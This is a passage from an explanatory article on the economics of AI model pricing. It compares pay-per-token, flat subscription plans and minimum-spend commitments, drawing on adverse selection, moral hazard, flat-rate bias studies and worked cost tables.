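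The provider can track the user's experience by testing slightly different prices, and its losses from not knowing that experience grow slowly with the number of calls. If calls are expensive to serve, the provider also has to learn when to give up on a user, and the losses grow faster. Published API prices don't adjust to individual users in this way, so the user has to decide from the first few calls whether the model is worth paying for.

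### Who chooses a flat plan

Flat plans attract heavy users, an example of adverse selection, in which an offer attracts the customers who cost the seller most.

If ten customers cost between $10 and $100 a month to serve, in steps of $10, a flat fee of $55 would cover the average cost. If another company sold metered access at cost, the five lightest users would leave for it, the average cost of the rest would rise to $80, and the fee would have to rise too. Then the next lightest would leave, and so on until only the $100 customer was left.

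AI subscriptions haven't collapsed like this, probably in part because metered access is so expensive. If serving costs 15 cents per dollar of list price, even the lightest of the ten users would pay $67 a month by the token, so all ten prefer the $55 plan. A price war that pushed API prices closer to cost would therefore make it harder to keep light users on a flat fee. The plans' usage caps also help prevent a collapse.

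### What free extra use does

A flat fee also changes what people do after they have bought it. Economists call this moral hazard: people use more of something when somebody else pays for the extra. (Smolin also applies the term to the customer's hidden choice of how to divide tokens among tasks.)

Suppose a programmer could have 100 conversations a month with a coding agent, the best worth $2.00, the next $1.98, and so on down to 2 cents. The list price of each conversation is 98 cents, and serving it costs the provider about 15 cents. The programmer would have 51 conversations when paying by the token and all 100 on a flat plan.

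The 49 extra conversations are worth $24.50 to the programmer and cost the provider about $7. Only the last seven are worth less than they cost to serve, so when the provider has spare capacity, the extra use is mostly a good thing, even though the provider earns nothing from it. On a busy afternoon, the same conversations could displace customers who would have paid $48 for them.

Flat fees, like the fixed price per answer, can give the provider a reason to do less computation. Feng and Stiller also found that a model company paid a flat fee strictly prefers less computation once it bears part of the cost of the extra work, and is otherwise indifferent.

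### Paying too much for a flat rate

Some lighter users also choose flat plans. Train, McFadden and Ben-Akiva (1987), in *The Demand for Local Telephone Service*, found that households preferred a flat rate to metered calls even when both would have cost them the same. Economists call this flat-rate bias.

Lambrecht and Skiera (2006), in *Paying Too Much and Being Happy About It*, found that many customers of an internet provider chose a flat rate when they would have paid less on a metered tariff. They suggested that some people overestimate how much they will use, some pay to avoid an unexpectedly high bill, and others dislike feeling that a meter is running, as in a taxi. Customers who overpaid for a flat rate were not noticeably more likely to leave, while those who overpaid for metered access were, so a provider has little reason to steer customers away from a flat rate that costs them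 more.

The bias may not last. Miravete (2003), in *Choosing the Wrong Calling Plan?*, found that telephone customers in Kentucky switched tariffs to save fairly small amounts. But their bills showed their usage, whereas a Claude or ChatGPT subscriber sees a percentage, which makes it hard to work out what the same month would have cost by the token.

A subscriber who pays $100 a month and uses $60 of tokens at list price overpays by $40. Most AI subscribers may not overpay, though. If serving subscribers cost Anthropic 59 cents per dollar of fees and 10 cents per dollar of list-price use, as the earlier rough estimates suggest, subscribers got on average nearly $6 of list-price use per dollar of fees, but heavy users raise that average considerably. A light user who feels free to experiment may still consider the extra $40 well spent.

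### A product that might fail or take off

Suppose a developer is about to start a project whose monthly usage, at list prices, will be $10, $500 or $10,000. The developer can pay per token, commit to spending at least $2,000 a month in return for 25 per cent off, or buy a $200 plan that stops at $2,000 of usage.

| Usage at list price | Probability | Pay-per-token | $2,000 minimum, 25% off | $200 plan |
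|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 50% | $10 | $2,000 | $200 |
| $500 | 30% | $500 | $2,000 | $200 |
| $10,000 | 20% | $10,000 | $7,500 | $200, with $8,000 of usage unserved |
| Average bill | | $2,155 | $3,100 | $200 |

The commitment is cheaper than pay-per-token when usage exceeds $2,000, which happens only one time in five. It then saves $2,500, but otherwise it costs an extra $1,500 or $1,990. If the relative odds of the two smaller outcomes stayed the same, the chance of success would have to be about 42 per cent for the commitment to break even. At the current odds, it would break even if the provider lowered the minimum to about $820.

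The provider's results are almost the reverse. This table shows what it keeps if serving costs 15 cents per dollar of list-price usage:

| Usage at list price | Pay-per-token | $2,000 minimum | $200 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $9 | $1,999 | $199 |
| $500 | $425 | $1,925 | $125 |
| $10,000 | $8,500 | $6,000 | −$100 |
| Average | $1,832 | $2,777 | $117 |

If the product fails, a developer on pay-per-token loses almost nothing, but a provider that set aside enough chips for average usage is left with about $320 worth of them idle. With the commitment, the developer pays $1,990 for tokens it doesn't use, and the provider does very well. On the $200 plan, the developer overpays by $190.

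At $500 of usage, neither the developer nor the provider loses out under pay-per-token pricing. The commitment costs the developer $1,500 more than pay-per-token, while the plan costs $300 less and still earns the provider $125.

If the product takes off, the pay-per-token developer pays $10,000. That is harmless if each user brings in more than their tokens cost, but a developer who charges a flat fee, or nothing, has to find most of the money elsewhere. Under the commitment, the provider gives up $2,500 compared with list price but keeps $6,000. Under the plan, the provider loses $100 and the developer has to turn away four-fifths of the demand.

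The plan's $200 average bill therefore isn't comparable with the other two, because it covers an average of only $555 of usage instead of $2,155. If each dollar of usage is worth more than about $1.22 to the developer, pay-per-token is the better choice despite its larger bill. Buying the missing $8,000 at list price would bring the plan's average to $1,800, less than either alternative. This combination suits a programmer with an unpredictable workload, but a company can't use it to serve customers because subscriptions cover only the subscriber's own work.

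The provider can carry the uncertainty more cheaply because, like a cloud company, it pools many customers. If 100 such developers succeed or fail independently, their total usage typically differs from the average by only about 18 per cent. That favours pay-per-token for new products, unless they all succeed or fail together.

The developer can also wait before committing. Suppose the first month reveals which of the three outcomes has happened, and usage then stays the same. On average, committing for a year from the start costs $37,200, and paying by the token all year costs $25,860. Paying by the token for one month and then committing only if usage has reached $10,000 costs $20,360. Waiting costs a developer whose product succeeds $2,500, which is one month's discount, but saves one whose product fails nearly $24,000 over the year. Bergemann and Wang similarly suggest that the length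 of a commitment should depend on how accurately buyers can forecast.
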